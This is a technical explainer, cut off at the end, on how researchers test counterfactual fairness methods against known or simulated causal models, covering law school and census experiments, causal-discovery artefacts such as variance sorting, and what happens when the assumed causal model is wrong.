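The gap closes slowly as ρ approaches 1, so the distinction can still matter in practice even if, as a defender of parity might argue, ρ is probably high for something like a test score. For the law school's predictor 2X + 20A − 75, the mean absolute gap is 8.0 marks when ρ is 0.5, 3.6 when ρ is 0.9, and 1.1 when ρ is 0.99.

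## What have these tests found about fairness methods?

In tests with a known causal model, some fairness methods reached a counterfactual gap of exactly zero. They either ignored every feature that the protected attribute A affects or used the true background variables or counterfactuals. Methods that had to estimate the counterfactuals usually reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Most corrections made predictions of the recorded outcomes less accurate.

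### The law school illustration

Kusner and colleagues included a test of this kind in the 2017 paper that introduced counterfactual fairness. They assumed that a student's knowledge K, which nobody measured, affects three recorded results: the grade average before law school (GPA), the entrance test score (LSAT) and the first-year average (FYA). Race R and sex S affect all three as well:

$$\text{GPA} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 K + \alpha_2 R + \alpha_3 S + \varepsilon_G, \qquad \text{FYA} = \gamma_1 K + \gamma_2 R + \gamma_3 S + \varepsilon_F,$$

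$$\text{LSAT} \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda), \qquad \ln \lambda = \beta_0 + \beta_1 K + \beta_2 R + \beta_3 S.$$

K and the two noise terms ε follow normal distributions. Kusner and colleagues estimated the coefficients from the survey of 21,790 students and then treated the fitted model as the true model.

Kusner and colleagues tested two predictors of the first-year average: a full predictor that used GPA, LSAT, race and sex, and an unaware predictor that used only GPA and LSAT. They drew samples from the model with the observed race and sex and again with counterfactual values, fitted the predictors to both sets of samples, and overlaid the two distributions of predictions in plots, without reporting a numerical gap. The distributions moved apart when race changed, more for the full predictor than for the unaware one, but almost coincided when sex changed.

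Both predictors looked fair with respect to sex because sex had little effect on grades and LSAT scores in the fitted model. The weights for men and women were 0.93 and 1.06 in the GPA equation, and both were 1.1 in the LSAT equation. Changing a student's sex therefore changed their GPA by 0.13 and did not affect their expected LSAT score. These small effects are enough to explain the unaware predictor's result. The full predictor also uses sex directly, so its weight on sex must have been small too. Either predictor could have failed in a model where sex had a larger effect on grades.

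In 2023 Zuo, Khalili and Zhang fitted a different causal model to the same survey and found that changing sex shifted an uncorrected linear predictor's predictions by 0.13 on average, in absolute terms. This was small compared with the predictor's typical error of about 0.93 in predicting the first-year average.

Kusner and colleagues did not run the check on their own two predictors. One used only the inferred K and is fair by their lemma if the model is right. The other used the parts of GPA and LSAT that race and sex did not explain. This second predictor would probably have shown a gap, because race multiplies the expected LSAT score in the Poisson equation and so lowers it by more points for high scorers, whereas the correction shifts everyone in a group by the same amount. The full predictor had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 0.873, and the unaware one had 0.894. The predictor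 built on unexplained parts had an RMSE of 0.918, 5% above the full predictor's, and the one built on K had 0.929, 6% above.

### Choosing features from a partly known graph

In 2022, Zuo and colleagues built random linear models to test a method that needs only part of the causal graph. Data often don't determine which way an arrow points. For instance, if all we know about X and Y is that they are correlated, X → Y and Y → X fit equally well. A partial graph leaves such arrows without a direction, so it represents a set of possible graphs. A feature is a definite non-descendant of A if A affects it in none of those graphs, and a possible descendant if A affects it in only some of them.

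Zuo and colleagues tested two ways of choosing features. The strict version uses only definite non-descendants, and the relaxed version adds possible descendants. They compared both with a full predictor, an unaware predictor, and an "oracle" that used every non-descendant in the true graph. All five were linear regressions. Every arrow in the reference models had a positive or negative weight with an absolute value between 0.5 and 2, so no direct effect was weak. The table gives averages over 100 random graphs of each size.

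| Predictor | Gap, 10 variables | RMSE, 10 variables | Gap, 40 variables | RMSE, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.288 | 0.62 | 0.095 | 0.60 |
| Unaware | 0.200 | 0.64 | 0.075 | 0.60 |
| Relaxed | 0.023 | 1.03 | 0.009 | 0.76 |
| Oracle | 0 | 1.07 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Strict | 0 | 1.14 | 0 | 0.80 |

The strict version eliminates the gap, but on ten-variable graphs its error is 83% higher than the full predictor's. Most of that increase comes from excluding A's descendants, since the oracle, which knows the whole graph and excludes only those descendants, has an error 71% higher than the full predictor's. Not knowing the whole graph makes the strict version's error only 7% higher than the oracle's. The relaxed version is slightly more accurate than the oracle because it sometimes uses a feature that A affects, which is also why its gap is not zero.

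Race and sex may be easier cases than these simulations. Zuo and colleagues prove that if nothing in the graph causes A, the partial graph is enough to determine whether each feature is a descendant of A, and the strict version then uses the same features as the oracle. The simulations picked A at random from the variables and did not rely on this assumption.

They did rely on it for a set of 395 real student records, where they estimated the counterfactuals. In the inferred graph, sex affected only four features: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. Dropping these descendants, along with sex itself, reduced the gap in predicted mathematics grades from 0.76 to zero and raised the RMSE only from 3.49 to 3.51.

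### Using the features that A affects

Zuo, Khalili and Zhang proposed a way to use the descendants of A in prediction. Their method calculates a person's features under every value of A, averages them, and gives the predictor this average and the person's background variables U. Any predictor trained on these inputs is counterfactually fair if the calculated counterfactuals are correct.

Most of their experiments use models fitted to real records, but one uses equations they wrote themselves:

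$$X = \sin U_1 + \cos(U_2 A) + A + 0.1, \qquad Y = 0.2X^2 + 1.2X + 0.2.$$

A is 1 for 40% of people, and U₁ and U₂ are independent standard normal variables. The researchers simulated 3,000 people and gave the fairness methods the true equations and counterfactuals. They trained a linear regression for each method on 80% of the people and repeated this with five random splits.

| Method | Mean absolute gap | Mean squared error |
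|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Counterfactual records added to the training data | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Penalty on the gap during training | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Background variables only | 0 | 0.79 |
| Average of factual and counterfactual features, plus U | 0 | 0.47 |

The penalty method was less fair and less accurate than both zero-gap methods. The comparison used only one penalty weight, 0.05, so it does not show how the method would perform at its best setting.

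How good is an error of 0.47? Zhou and colleagues' formula for the unavoidable cost of fairness answers this. Changing A from 0 to 1 changes X by cos U₂ and changes Y by

$$\cos U_2\,(1.64 + 0.4\sin U_1 + 0.2\cos U_2).$$

The square of this change averages 1.88 over the population. Multiplying by the variance of A, 0.24, gives 0.45, and no counterfactually fair predictor can have a lower expected squared error in this model. The averaging method comes close to that limit. The method that uses only the background variables has a much higher error. Much of that error comes from using a linear regression on U₁ and U₂, which cannot fit sines and cosines, rather than from the fairness requirement.

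This simulation also gave the methods information that no real record contains. For a person in group 0, cos(U₂A) equals 1 whatever U₂ is, so her record contains no information about U₂. But the value of X she would have in group 1 depends on U₂, so even someone who knew the equations could not work out her counterfactual from her record.

### Averaging predictions instead of features

Zhou and colleagues average a person's factual and counterfactual predictions instead of her features. In 2024, they tested this method on four simulated causal models. In each, A is 0 or 1, U is standard normal, and X is a weighted sum of A and U. The outcome depends on U and on either X or X³, and is either a number or a yes-or-no result. The baselines were an uncorrected predictor, a predictor that uses only U, and Zuo, Khalili and Zhang's method. Methods that use U or counterfactuals were given the true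 ones.

All three corrections had a gap of zero, and averaging the predictions gave the lowest error. This advantage would disappear with enough data. If U is independent of A, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid U] = P(A=0)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A=0] + P(A=1)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A=1],$$

and the right-hand side is what Zhou and colleagues' method computes when the predictor it starts from is the best possible. A predictor trained on the true U aims at the left-hand side. The two methods have the same target, so the difference in error reflects how well each learned it from a limited sample. (The main results use a nearest-neighbour predictor, which bases each prediction on the most similar people in the training data.)

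Perfect fairness reduces accuracy much more in the cubic world than in the linear one. If every weight is 1 and A is a fair coin toss, A changes everyone's outcome by 1 in the linear world, so perfect fairness raises the best possible mean squared error from 1 to 1.25. In the cubic world, A changes the outcome by 3U² + 3U + 1. This change averages 4, but its square averages 43, and the error rises from 1 to 11.75. If A changed everyone's outcome by 4 in a linear world, the error would rise only to 5. The increase in error depends on the squared effect of A, so large effects on a few people can increase it greatly.

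For yes-or-no outcomes, Zhou and colleagues measure error with cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions. The unavoidable increase in error from counterfactual fairness is then the mutual information between A and the outcome given U. This measures how much knowing A helps us predict the outcome for someone whose background (U) we already know. It is zero if A adds no information, and at most 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if A is binary.

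The researchers then added normally distributed noise to the counterfactuals and to U. The gap reappeared for all three corrections and tended to grow with the noise, though averaging the predictions remained the best of the three at every noise level. One reason is that an inaccurate counterfactual record may not resemble any record in the training data, so the predictor handles it badly. Zhou and colleagues therefore also train on the estimated counterfactual records, labeling each with the person's actual outcome. In a simulated version of the law school data, with sex as the protected attribute and the true counterfactuals hidden from the methods, the predictor with this extra training had a smaller gap and a smaller error than either of the other two corrections. The uncorrected predictor was more accurate but had the largest gap.

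### Counterfactuals from a fitted network

When researchers have no equations, they often estimate counterfactuals with a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a record into a few numbers that stand in for the background variables, and the decoder rebuilds the record from those numbers and A. To estimate a counterfactual, researchers change A before decoding.

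Zuo, Khalili and Zhang ran their methods with two earlier autoencoders in place of the true equations. The table gives results for the autoencoder that uses separate background variables for the features A affects and those it does not. The protected attribute is sex. The census task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the law school task is to predict the first-year average.

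| Method | Census gap | Census accuracy | Law school gap | Law school squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.229 | 81.7% | 0.134 | 0.868 |
| Counterfactual records added to the training data | 0.185 | 80.5% | 0.176 | 0.878 |
| Penalty on the gap | 0.082 | 79.1% | 0.099 | 0.870 |
| Average of factual and counterfactual features, plus U | 0.016 | 79.3% | 0.108 | 0.869 |

The averaging method, which scored exactly zero with the true equations, removed 93% of the gap on the census records but only 20% on the law school records. With the other autoencoder, it removed about half of the law school gap. The guarantee holds only if the method uses the same background variables for both members of a pair. A fitted encoder may well infer different ones from the factual and counterfactual records, which would explain why some of the gap remains. Adding counterfactual records to the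 training data made the law school predictor less fair than it was with no correction.

These gaps are only as reliable as the autoencoders, which produced the counterfactuals used both by the methods and to score them. Synthetic data avoid this problem. Kher and colleagues (2025) replaced the autoencoder with a neural causal model, which follows a given causal graph, and trained the predictor with a penalty based on their distribution-based fairness score. They reported that this approach balanced fairness and accuracy better than existing methods did, on both synthetic and benchmark data.

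### A predictor that learns from many causal models

FairPFN (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need a causal model at prediction time. Its developers generated many synthetic datasets, each from a different random causal model. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate the outcomes people would have had if A had no effect. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict those outcomes from the biased records. A user only needs to give it a new table of records and say which column is the protected attribute.

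FairPFN performed strongly against the baselines in removing the effects of A, both on causal models that its developers built by hand and on real data. This is an achievement because most of the methods above need the causal graph, the equations or the counterfactuals themselves. But the records alone don't determine whether scores in group 1 follow the ordinary or the reversed equations, so FairPFN's answer has to depend on which kind of model was more common in its training data. Its causal assumptions are therefore in the synthetic models it was trained on, where users are less likely to look for them than in a causal graph.

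### Testing an audit measure

Researchers can also use a known causal model to test a tool for detecting unfairness. In *Prediction Sensitivity*, Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022) proposed a measure that an auditor can calculate for every decision a deployed classifier makes. It estimates whether the decision would have been different if the person had belonged to another group. It accounts for correlations between group membership and other features, and does not require knowing the person's group at the time of the decision. Testing such a measure requires people whose true counterfactual predictions are known, so that researchers can check whether the measure is high when the actual and counterfactual predictions are far apart. They found that the measure was effective at detecting violations of counterfactual fairness.

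A measure based only on how the prediction responds to A would make the same mistakes as an attribute flip, because it would ignore A's effect on the other features. An exact measure has to weight the prediction's response to each feature by A's effect on that feature. In a linear model, the correlations between A and the features give the right weights if A is uncorrelated with the background variables.

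### Language models that write about invented people

In October 2026, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, used a known causal model to test text. Their system writes short stories about fictional people, such as test applicants for an employment service, and removes effects of sex or race that the user selects. One of their four datasets, Census-Synth, comes from equations they wrote themselves. Sex is 1 for women, and each of the other variables is a score that the model then cuts into categories:

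$$\text{education} = -0.15 - 0.35\,\text{sex} + 0.35\,\text{age} + \varepsilon_E,$$

$$\text{employment} = -0.10 - 0.25\,\text{sex} - 0.10\,\text{age} + 0.75\,\text{education} + \varepsilon_M,$$

$$\text{salary} = -0.25 - 0.35\,\text{sex} + 0.25\,\text{age} + 0.55\,\text{education} + 0.75\,\text{employment} + \varepsilon_S.$$

A hidden variable influences both sex and age, so women in this population tend to be older than men.

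The system, not the language model, chooses the characters' attributes. It first identifies which attributes a prompt supplies and which it requests. It then fits a statistical model to population records, adapts those records to remove the selected effects, and draws a set of attribute values from the adapted population. Finally, it tells the language model to write a story that contains those values.

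To measure the result, the researchers turned the stories back into data. A second language model read each story and answered a multiple-choice question about each requested attribute, with "Answer not available" as an option. Out of up to four stories per prompt, the researchers kept the first in which this model could identify every attribute. In a check across the four datasets, the second model's answers matched the requested values in 98.7% to 99.99% of cases, depending on which model wrote the stories.

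Okanović and colleagues divide the difference between the sexes into three parts. The direct effect is the effect of changing sex while earlier attributes, such as education, keep their values. The indirect effect passes through those attributes. The spurious effect arises because sex and age share a cause. The researchers calculated the true values for Census-Synth from a million simulated draws. The table gives percentage points, averaged over four language models with 4 to 31 billion parameters. The employment columns concern not working full-time and come from prompts that supplied the other attributes and asked for the person's sex. The salary columns concern earning less than $50,000 and come from a test in which the user allowed effects of sex that pass through education.

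| Effect selected for removal | Employment, before | Employment, after | Salary, before | Salary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.39 | 0.19 | 6.65 | 2.25 |
| Indirect | 4.49 | 0.98 | 6.96 | 7.26 |
| Spurious | 1.44 | 0.07 | 4.34 | 0.05 |
| All three (total difference) | 8.44 | 0.97 | 9.27 | 4.15 |

The system removed most of each effect on employment. The indirect effect on salary remained because the user had allowed the paths through education. A third of the direct effect on salary also remained, even though the allowed paths do not include it.

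The spurious effects favour women in this population, because women tend to be older and older people earn more. The parts of the salary difference add up as 6.65 + 6.96 − 4.34 = 9.27, where the negative term is the spurious effect. Removing only the spurious effect would therefore widen the difference between men and women.

Results were similar when the researchers pooled Census-Synth with three large American surveys. Removing all three effects reduced the average total difference from 6.6 to 0.5 points for the last attribute in each causal sequence, such as salary or diabetes. All four language models gave much the same results, as expected, because the system fixes the attributes before the model writes. The removal test did not include a rival fairness method. The researchers compared their system with ordinary prompting only on how well the stories reproduced the original population's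 effects. In that comparison, total differences were off by an average of 4 to 7 points with ordinary prompting of Llama 3-8B and about 0.6 points with the system.

Removing these effects is a different goal from full counterfactual fairness, because the effects are averages over groups and opposite changes for different people could cancel. The stories also do not form counterfactual pairs. Each describes a newly invented person, and the researchers estimated the effects statistically from 8,192 stories. They prove that removing all directed effects achieves demographic parity within groups that share background attributes such as age, meaning that the generated attributes have the same distribution for both sexes in each group. The system can also remove spurious associations, which counterfactual fairness does not require. The test could not detect stereotypes in the wording of a story,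 because the second language model recorded only a fixed list of attributes.

### Swapping demographic words

Most fairness tests of language models change a word in the prompt, such as "female" to "male", and compare the responses, without using a causal model of the person. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should matter to the answer.

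They used the pairs in which it should not matter to study reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model produces responses and learns from the scores they receive. The scores came from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. It tended to score the same response higher when the prompt described a white or male person. The researchers started with a small language model that they had trained on 10,000 conversations that did not refer to people. After 1,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, its responses were more helpful, but its yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, depended more on race and gender than before.

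Demir and colleagues then tried four changes to the training, which all slowed the growth of the differences but did not prevent it. The changes had little effect on general quality, since every version ended with a similar reward on prompts that did not mention people. The change that did best on open-ended responses swaps the demographic words in the responses to one prompt, so that the reward model can score both sets of responses under the same prompt. It then pushes the average scores together. Another change, which pushes the model towards the same next word under both prompts, did well on yes-or-no questions but much less well on open-ended responses, so a test that used only yes-or-no questions would have overrated it.

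Swapping words is an attribute flip. Suppose a prompt describes a woman who left work for three years to raise children. Replacing "woman" with "man" keeps the three-year break, even if a man with the same background would have been less likely to take it. The swap tests how the model responds to the word itself, but misses any effect of sex on the rest of the description. That may be what a developer wants to test when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet. But a model that ranks job applicants could treat the two versions of every application identically and still let the effect of sex on people's careers influence its rankings.

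### Which methods close the gap, and what does it cost?

Predictors had exactly zero counterfactual unfairness when they used only non-descendants of the protected attribute A, used only the true background variables, or combined the true factual and counterfactual records in a way that does not depend on which is which. Using only the definite non-descendants raised the error by 33% to 83% in the random linear models, depending on the size of the graph, and by less than 1% on the student records.

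Leaving out A while keeping its descendants barely reduced accuracy but did little to reduce unfairness. In the random linear models, the unaware predictor was only 8% to 31% less unfair than the full one. Penalties and extra counterfactual training records had more varied results. In the 2023 simulation, the penalty removed 79% of the gap and the extra records removed 57%, but adding extra records in the same way to the law school data widened the gap by about 30%.

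Methods that guarantee perfect fairness lost that guarantee when they had to estimate the counterfactuals, and how much unfairness returned depended more on the estimates than on the method. Averaging factual and counterfactual features left 0%, 7%, 49% or 80% of the original gap, depending on the data and the source of the counterfactuals. In the 80% case, accuracy barely fell, but the method removed only a fifth of the gap.

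Part of a fair predictor's extra error is unavoidable, and the rest comes from the method. In the 2023 simulation, the predictor that used only the background variables had an error of 0.79, of which 0.45 was unavoidable and the other 0.34 was unrelated to fairness. Few of these studies separate the two parts, although researchers can calculate the unavoidable part from the equations they wrote before training a predictor.

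## When does passing show only what was built into the test?

If a method can be proved fair under the causal model that generates the test data, it will pass the test regardless of what is true of real people. Passing confirms the proof and its implementation in code, but it is not evidence that the method would treat real applicants fairly.

### The circularity objection

The objection has two premises:

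1. The method is counterfactually fair if causal model M is true.
2. The researcher uses M to generate the test data and the counterfactuals.

The method will therefore pass. This was certain before anyone ran the test, so the result gives someone who doubted M no reason to doubt it less.

The argument is valid, so anyone who disputes its conclusion has to reject a premise. The second premise is usually true by design, but the first is less certain because the proofs tend to concern a predictor that uses the true background variables or coefficients, and in practice a method has only estimates of them.

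Kusner and colleagues describe their law school experiment as a measurement of how their algorithm behaves with a limited sample when the assumed model is true, which a proof does not show. In the student model, a method that estimates the ten-point effect from 1,000 students, half of them in each group, typically has a gap of half a mark. If only 10 of the 1,000 belong to group 1, the gap rises to 2.5 marks, even though every assumption is still correct.

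Simulation can also expose a fault that more data would not cure. The algorithm that Kusner and colleagues propose infers a person's background variables U and reports the average prediction over all the values of U that fit the record. Their lemma covers functions of U itself. The reported average is a function of the record, which A affects. Take the student model with luck, where preparation P and luck L have weights 4 and 3 in group 0 but 3 and 4 in group 1. A method that knows these equations exactly will estimate P as

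$$\frac{4(X-70)}{25} \ \text{ in group 0}, \qquad \frac{3(X-60)}{25} \ \text{ in group 1}.$$

If the method predicts 65 plus ten times this estimate, a student's two predictions differ by 2.8|P|, which averages 2.2 marks. The first premise is false for this method, and a test on simulated pairs would show this.

The reply does not cover whether M is true, as Kusner and colleagues accept. They call structural equations generally unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable, and treat the untestable parts of a causal model as provisional conjectures. Their experiment also provides little evidence on the finite-sample question, because they checked only the two uncorrected predictors and did not vary the sample size. They treated as true the same model they had used to build their predictor based on knowledge (K), so a pass by that predictor would not have been evidence for the model.

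### A score that one method cannot lose

*Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated hospital patients to show that causal knowledge can ease conflicts between goals such as accuracy, fairness and privacy. The task is to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Age group A affects a laboratory result X₁, the type of insurance Z, and readmission. The researchers count the path through the laboratory result as legitimate, and the direct path and the path through insurance as unfair. The hospital, E, also affects readmission and leaves an artefact X₂ in the data that has no effect on patients. The researchers describe the model as linear, fully specified and known, although insurance and readmission are yes-or-no variables made by applying a threshold to a score.

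The study compared five methods on 6,000 simulated patients, with five random seeds. Its causal method receives the graph but not the equations. The method drops A, Z and X₂ and predicts from X₁ and E.

One of the scores Binkyte and colleagues use, explainability, is the share of the variation in predictions that remains after they set Z and X₂ to their averages. Their causal method uses neither variable, so it scores 1 on any data. They say that the score favours their method by construction and that the 1 is not an empirical finding.

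The fairness score has the same defect. It measures how much a prediction changes when Z changes and the other features stay fixed, so it is always zero for a method that ignores Z. This is an attribute flip applied to insurance, not a counterfactual gap. Moving a patient to the other age group would shift X₁ by 0.8, so a method that predicts from X₁ has a gap under full counterfactual fairness. Binkyte and colleagues regard the effect of age through X₁ as acceptable.

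Other results could have gone either way. The causal method was the most accurate, but it was also the only one given the hospital as a feature. For patients from a hospital absent from the training data, it did worse than a method that used less causal knowledge but had trained on a wider range of simulated hospitals. This result is more informative than the perfect explainability score.

### Four degrees of help

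How much a pass shows depends on how much of the reference model the researcher hands over.

| What the method receives | What it has to work out | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| The true equations | Each person's background variables | The algebra and the program are right, and the method copes with any uncertainty about U |
| The true graph | The form and size of A's effects, unless it drops all descendants of A | If it drops them, the program followed the graph; otherwise, it estimated the effects well in this reference model |
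| The right family of equations, such as linear with independent noise | The coefficients | The sample was large enough for equations of this family |
| Data only | Everything, including which variables A affects | The method's built-in preferences suit this reference model |

In the student model, a method that has only the graph can pass by ignoring the score and predicting 65 for everyone, which is fair but useless for telling students apart. A method that also knows that group membership shifts scores by a constant can estimate and remove the shift, which brings the counterfactual difference close to zero while still telling students apart. That result holds only for models with a constant shift, because the same correction would fail if belonging to group 1 reversed the effect of preparation.

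A method that has only the records of A and X cannot determine which affects the other. If it infers that X affects A, it will treat the score as safe to use and predict 1.5X − 32.5, with a gap of 15 marks.

Kusner and colleagues similarly grade their own approaches by the assumptions each requires. Using only recorded variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute requires knowing part of the causal order, while inferring the latent variables U requires assumptions about unmeasured causes or the form of the equations.

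Even the most impressive-looking result, a pass on data alone, may reflect how the test was built. If the data don't determine the answer and the method still keeps getting it right, it must be using something else, possibly a regularity in how researchers write simulations.

### How simulated data give away the causal order

Consider a chain of three variables, each with its own standard normal noise:

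$$V_1 = U_1, \qquad V_2 = V_1 + U_2, \qquad V_3 = V_2 + U_3.$$

Each variable has the variation of the one before it plus its own, so the variances are 1, 2 and 3. An algorithm can recover the graph exactly, without any causal reasoning, by sorting the variables by variance and regressing each on those before it. Regressing V₂ on V₁ gives a slope of 1, and regressing V₃ on both gives a slope of 1 on V₂ and 0 on V₁.

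The records do not justify this confidence. They fit the reversed chain just as well:

$$V_3 = U_3', \qquad V_2 = \tfrac{2}{3}V_3 + U_2', \qquad V_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}V_2 + U_1',$$

where the new noise terms have variances 3, 2/3 and 1/2. Sorting works only because the simulation gave every variable noise of the same size and left the units alone. If someone records V₁ in units a tenth as large, its variance becomes 100, and the algorithm concludes that V₂ causes both of the others.

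Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, measured how common this pattern is in simulations. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without cycles.) In random linear models with weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, a common choice, on average more than 94% of the causal paths ran from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. Sorting and regressing did about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two algorithms that learn a graph by continuous optimisation. When every variable was rescaled to a variance of 1, NOTEARS and GOLEM no longer recovered the graph. In a real dataset of protein measurements, only about 57% of paths ran from lower to higher variance, close to the 50% expected by chance.

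Sorting by variance can work when the noise variances are unequal, but it can fail when they shrink along the chain. In one of their examples, the noise variances are 4, 2 and 1, and the variables' total variances are 4, 6 and 5, so sorting puts the last variable before the middle one.

Rescaling does not remove every clue to causal direction. In the chain above, the correlation rises from 0.71 between V₁ and V₂ to 0.82 between V₂ and V₃, because inherited variation grows relative to each variable's own noise. Reisach and colleagues drew 100,000 random three-variable chains, rescaled them, and guessed that causation runs in the direction in which correlations strengthen. They were right 73% of the time.

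Researchers have since found more patterns of this kind, and repairs have tended to leave new ones. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) uses R², the share of a variable's variance that the other variables explain. R² does not depend on units and often rises along the causal order, but not always. In the chain above, the values are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.67. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) proposes rescaling each variable during the simulation, before it affects the next, and finds no usable R² pattern in common settings. Herman, Wahl and colleagues point out in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) that in denser graphs, R² tends to fall along the causal order after this repair. They argue that real data should show a mild version of that reversed pattern, so a simulation with no pattern would also be unrealistic.

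Changing the equations cannot solve the whole problem, because an algorithm can also estimate the causal order from the shape of a random graph. In *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) count each variable's "relatives", which are the variable itself, its direct and indirect causes, and everything that any of these affect. An effect always has at least as many relatives as its cause. In random graphs with about one to five arrows per variable, it usually has more, and an algorithm can estimate the number by counting the variables it is correlated with.

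The variance shortcut still works on some new benchmarks. In *Composable Causality* (2026), a benchmark for data recorded over time, variance sorting scored 0.93 out of 1 for recovering arrows correctly, compared with 0.99 for DYNOTEARS, a specialised algorithm. Methods that ignore the scale of the data gained nothing from the shortcut.

### When the order matters for a fairness method

These artefacts cannot help a fairness method that receives the true graph. They also matter little if the researcher can assume that nothing causes A, as many do for race and sex, and that the equations are linear with noise independent of A. The method can then correct the features using only their group averages, whatever the causal order of the features.

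The order matters when A may have causes of its own, as religion or disability can, or when the method treats some causal paths as fair and others as unfair. It also matters when a method fits non-linear equations one feature at a time, because that requires knowing which features come first.

Suppose a method learns the order of variables in the student model by sorting their variances. Group membership (A) has a variance of 0.25 and the entrance score has a variance of 50, so the method correctly places A first. If the school stores the same students' scores as fractions of 100, the score's variance becomes 0.005. The method then places the score first and uses it uncorrected, so every student in group 1 loses 15 marks.

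Some algorithms are not vulnerable to this. According to the 2021 study of variance sorting, the results of PC, FGES and DirectLiNGAM should not depend on units. But the shape of the graph can still make a test easy for them. When each variable has more relatives than the one before it in the causal order, the data determine the direction of every arrow. The random models that Zuo and colleagues used in 2022 had two arrows per variable, a density at which this pattern is common. Their "partly known" graphs may therefore have been almost fully known, which could help explain why incomplete knowledge raised the error by only 7%.

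A chain would be a harder test, because correlations don't determine the direction of any of its arrows. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, compared two algorithms on graphs with 50 variables and found that the ranking depended on the type of graph. On random graphs, FLOP beat DirectLiNGAM, even though the data met all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. On chains, DirectLiNGAM won, because FLOP isn't designed to infer directions that correlations leave open, so its choice of directions was a guess.

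### Generators fitted to real records

Semi-synthetic data, which come from a generative model fitted to real records, are meant to make the reference model less arbitrary. Their counterfactuals are exact only for the simulated people, and the generator and the method under test may be wrong about real people in the same way.

At the law school that keeps records only of the students it admits, the recorded average scores differ between the groups by 3.8 points instead of ten. A linear generator fitted to these records would set the true effect in the simulation to 3.8 points. A fairness method that learned from the same records would show a gap of exactly zero on the simulated students, but about 12 marks on the real ones.

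Zhou and colleagues simulated law school data with gender as the protected attribute. They drew gender independently of U, so a condition that many fairness methods need was true by construction. The generator produces all the other features, including race, from U and gender, so switching a simulated student's gender can change that student's race. The researchers ran all five repetitions on the same simulated dataset, so the variation between runs does not reflect uncertainty about the generator.

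The generator and the method can also have similar designs. Zhou and colleagues made their prediction network close in size to the generator's. In a second test, on census records, one autoencoder generated the true counterfactuals and another of the same type estimated them. Only the generator's encoder used the outcome, so the two did not match perfectly, but estimating the counterfactuals with an unrelated type of model would have been harder. Zhou and colleagues say that their method needs further auditing before anyone applies it to real decisions.

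Semi-synthetic data are still useful for the finite-sample question because they can reproduce the group sizes, skewed distributions and correlations of real records. But Herman and colleagues note that such data often apply only to the field they came from and inherit the limitations of a finite original dataset.

### Rules for designing the test

Each of these faults suggests a precaution.

- Before running the test, work out which scores follow from a method's definition. Report them as checks on the program and leave them out of any ranking.
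- State whether each method received the equations, the graph, the family of equations or only data.
- Vary the things that the proof leaves open, such as the sample size, the share of people in the smallest group, and how much a record reveals about U.
- If a method learns its graph, change the units of every variable and run it again. Its predictions should stay the same. Run variance sorting alongside it, and if that does equally well, do not credit the method with finding causes.
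- Include chains and other graphs whose arrows the data cannot orient, and report how many arrows remain undirected.
- For semi-synthetic data, fit the generator and the fairness method to separate records, using different types of model. Check which features the generator allows A to change, and remove effects that make no sense, such as an effect of gender on race.
- Include at least one reference model that breaks an assumption of the method's proof. Kugler and colleagues recommend the same for algorithms that learn causal graphs: benchmarks should remove assumptions systematically, so that researchers learn when a method fails.

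## What happens when the assumed causal model is wrong?

A fairness method removes only the effects of the protected attribute A that its working model contains. If the working model omits an effect or gets its size wrong, some of that effect stays in the predictions. A check that takes its counterfactuals from the same working model will still show a gap of zero. A researcher needs a reference model that differs from the working model to expose the error.

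### Four kinds of error

Take the two-feature example again,

$$X_1 = 2A + U_1, \qquad X_2 = A + 0.5X_1 + U_2,$$

where A is a fair coin toss and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. A raises both features by 2. Suppose an analyst forgets the arrow from A to X₂ and regresses X₂ on X₁ alone. She gets a slope of 0.75 instead of 0.5, because X₁ picks up part of the missing effect. In her working model, A therefore raises X₂ by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. She corrects the sum of the features to match and predicts X₁ + X₂ − 3.5A. For a person with U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 3, this gives:

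| Record | X₁ | X₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual (A = 0) | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Counterfactual from the working model (A = 1) | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| True counterfactual (A = 1) | 3 | 5.5 | 5 |

Her check finds no gap for anyone, although everyone's true gap is 0.5. More data would not help, since the slope settles at 0.75. She could still detect the problem from the records, because the groups' average predictions also differ by 0.5, which could not happen if her model were right.

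A causal model can also have the right arrows but the wrong form for an equation. Suppose entrance scores are 70 + 5U in group 0 and 60 + 8U in group 1, but the law school assumes a constant shift of ten points. Its predictor, 2X + 20A − 75, gives 65 + 10U in group 0 and 65 + 16U in group 1. The gap between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions is therefore 6|U|, which averages 4.8 marks. The covariance test doesn't detect this error because the groups' average predictions are equal, even though predictions vary more in group 1.

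An unmeasured common cause and selected data are harder to spot. The table also includes an example of each from the linear model: the predictor X − 2.5A for the first, and the correction learned only from admitted students for the second.

| Error | Gap in the working model | True gap | Warning in the records |
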